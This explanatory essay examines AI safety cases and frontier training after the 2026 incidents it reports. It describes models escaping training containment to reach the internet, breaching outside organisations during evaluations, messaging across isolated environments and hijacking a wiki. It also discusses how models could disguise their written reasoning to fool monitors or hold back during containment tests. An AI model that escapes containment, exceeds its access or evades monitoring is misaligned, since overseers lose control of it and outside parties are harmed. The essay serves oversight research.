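According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.) OpenAI also isolated untrusted code more strictly, tightened network restrictions and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness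 Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023.

Under its new monitoring rule, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The rule allows an hour for this response on the assumption that serious harm takes longer. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the cost of running the models it covers.

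After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the models had broken into three organisations and that Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, which dated back to April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The false assumption here was that the evaluation environment was set up as its designers had intended.

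Any safety case for OpenAI's evaluation would have included the claim that the models could not get out of the test environment, but it might only have recorded that claim. The obvious evidence would have been that earlier models had stayed inside. But those models tended to give up at the first barrier, so they would probably have stayed inside a weak environment too. A reviewer who followed Bloomfield and Rushby and asked how likely this evidence would be if the claim were false would have seen that it gave the claim very little support. OpenAI told Axios that its incidents resulted partly from models advancing faster than it expected, and that kind of change makes old evidence about containment misleading.

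Writing the assumption down would have helped Anthropic even less, because a reader of the argument could not have seen that a setting was wrong. Someone needed to check the real environment before each run and confirm that nothing inside it could reach the outside world. A safety case would have helped only if it had required the result of that check as evidence.

OpenAI's containment failed again on 20 September, after the company had tightened it, when a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. This time the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according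 to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has also built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Feakins and colleagues complained that work on AI safety cases starts too late, and the incidents of 2026 support them. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed starting earlier, by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" because it doubts that arguments about AI can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

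The guidelines are mostly a list of good practices, but each practice supports an assumption that the safety of a training run depends on. The table draws on the summary in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

| Area | Assumption | What OpenAI proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Training has not rewarded the model for cheating | AI agents and people check the training data, and the scoring penalises attempts to exploit the test environment |
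| Alignment | The model does not behave well only because it recognises tests | Developers track how often it recognises them and set levels that block further progress |
| Containment | The model cannot leave its environment | Testers attack the environment, and every service the model could touch, using versions of the model from the run itself |
| Monitoring | The model's written reasoning reveals what it intends | Automated scorers never see that reasoning, so training does not teach the model to disguise it |
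| Monitoring | Somebody will respond in time | An alert goes to a person on call, and the affected run pauses automatically before it can cause harm |
| Monitoring | The records are true | Developers keep transcripts in storage that nobody can alter afterwards |

Testing containment with the model being trained is an improvement because it provides evidence about that model instead of weaker ones. The test would still fail if the model deliberately held back during the attack. The test itself is also risky, and OpenAI says a safety analysis must come first.

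Several senior leaders would have to approve the documentation, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* lists these leaders as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for a run would answer for its safety case and for any incidents, including in their performance reviews. Before a run, staff would also hold a "pre-mortem", imagining that it had gone badly and explaining why.

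One of the most useful but less prominent proposals is that developers should be able to trace everything they have used a model for, such as writing training data or scoring other models. They could then remove its effects if it turned out to be misaligned. Otherwise, a false assumption about one model can undermine the safety cases of several later models, and developers may not know that those cases relied on it.

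The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. It also leaves the decision with executives of a company that wants the run to continue. thezvi would ideally give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff too. In thezvi's view, the guidelines would be far better than current practice but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

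OpenAI has since gone further than documentation for training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company says it has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. It now thinks frontier models should train without live access to the internet. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the wording does not guarantee that either will do so every time.

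### Assumptions nobody wrote down

Indicators can track only assumptions that somebody has thought of. thezvi has this worry about OpenAI's proposal, under which developers would give a complete account of the remaining risks, because it depends on their ability to list them. In one case OpenAI disclosed in September, models had been exchanging requests and answers between training environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another. A careful safety case could easily cover escape to the internet but omit the possibility that two copies of a model might talk to each other.

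David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, makes a broader criticism in an essay for The Atlantic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge, which effectively guarantees failures. He wants AI companies to learn redundancy and planning from nuclear engineering and aviation. OpenAI could reply that it found the long-horizon model's problems because it let a few people use the model under supervision. That is a good reply if the first failure is small and repairable, but it doesn't address failures that are irreversible.

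OpenAI's main answer is to use several layers of protection, so that safety depends less on any one of them. If a model escapes, monitoring should detect it, and if monitoring misses the escape, the model's alignment should keep the model from doing harm. This addresses the objection because nobody has to know in advance why a layer will fail. The September breach supports this approach, since monitoring caught a containment failure that OpenAI had not foreseen.

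A replay of the Hugging Face attack offers weaker support. Business Today reports that, with the new monitoring in place, the system raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if staff had taken the full half-hour to decide, they would have had over 29 hours left. But the people who built the monitoring already knew about that attack, so catching it is less impressive than catching a new one.

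How much the layers help depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose that containment, monitoring and alignment each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. Now suppose that there is also a 2 per cent chance that the model is much more capable than anyone expected, and that all three layers then fail. The chance of a complete failure becomes

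0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 2.1 per cent,

which is 21 times higher. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower it only to about 2.0 per cent. The company would do better to look for a layer that a more capable model would not defeat.

OpenAI's layers share some weaknesses. Its monitoring relies partly on a model's written reasoning, and so does much of the evidence that the model is aligned, so a model that learned to write innocent-looking reasoning could undermine both. The monitoring also includes probes of the model's internal activity, and these should depend less on what the model writes. The means of stopping a model may also fail, as in an incident Robinson cites in which a "kill switch" did not stop a rogue agent. OpenAI's 35-second control is part of the shared systems that run its models, so each research project does not have to build its own switch.

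Developers can also learn from one another's incidents about assumptions they didn't know they were making. In September, OpenAI began letting any employee flag suspected misalignment. Separately from its legal duties to report incidents, it promised to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Another company could review its own safety cases after each report. The reports do not show how often such behaviour occurs, as OpenAI warns in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

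Their value also depends on what the company chooses to report. Earlier in the year, OpenAI knew that its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki but did not disclose it. The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Anyone reviewing a safety case that assumed such behaviour was rare would have wanted to know that it had happened again.

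Outsiders may notice assumptions that a company's own staff take for granted. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its work from inside. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's hope that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the plans, Apollo will examine four claims that would fit easily into a safety case:

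- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Transluce will receive documentation of OpenAI's safety cases while it looks for gaps in the company's alignment tests. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Of the four plans, METR's seems the most likely to reveal an assumption that nobody had written down.

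Critics think the access is too narrow for that purpose. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

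Von Arx has the stronger argument about unknown assumptions. A scope agreed in advance is another list of things somebody thought to check, and outsiders often learn what is missing from it through casual conversations. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, so they are not designed to establish whether an alert leads to the pause the company promised.
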